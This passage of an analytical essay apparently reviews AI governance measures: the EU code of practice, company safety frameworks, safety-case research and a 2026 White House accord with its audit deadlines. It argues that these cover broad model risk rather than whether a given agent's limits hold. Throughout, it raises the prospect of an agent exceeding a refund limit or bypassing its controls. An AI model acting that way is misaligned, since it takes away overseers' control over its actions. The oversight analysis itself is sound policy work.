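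The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to justify why the risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect its defeaters. But the justification covers severe, large-scale risks from a model, so it wouldn't establish whether a particular shop's agent can exceed its refund limit.

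The AI companies' frameworks have a similar focus. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set some of their risk thresholds by whether a model can complete certain tasks on its own. Such thresholds concern what a model could do without limits, not whether the limits on a particular agent work. The safety-case research these companies draw on also aims at acceptable risk. One of its founding papers, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm".

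Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made the most recent commitments in the White House accord, signed in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. These are layers of company management, not gates that each action must pass. They could also all fail from a common cause, because the company runs the first two, hires the auditor and supplies much of the information its board sees.

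The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

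The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the current deadlines, an auditor could also start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. For an auditor to assess a claim that a company's agents can't bypass their limits, the company would have to write down the claim and its assumptions, and provide access to the gates, the credentials and the records of failed tests.
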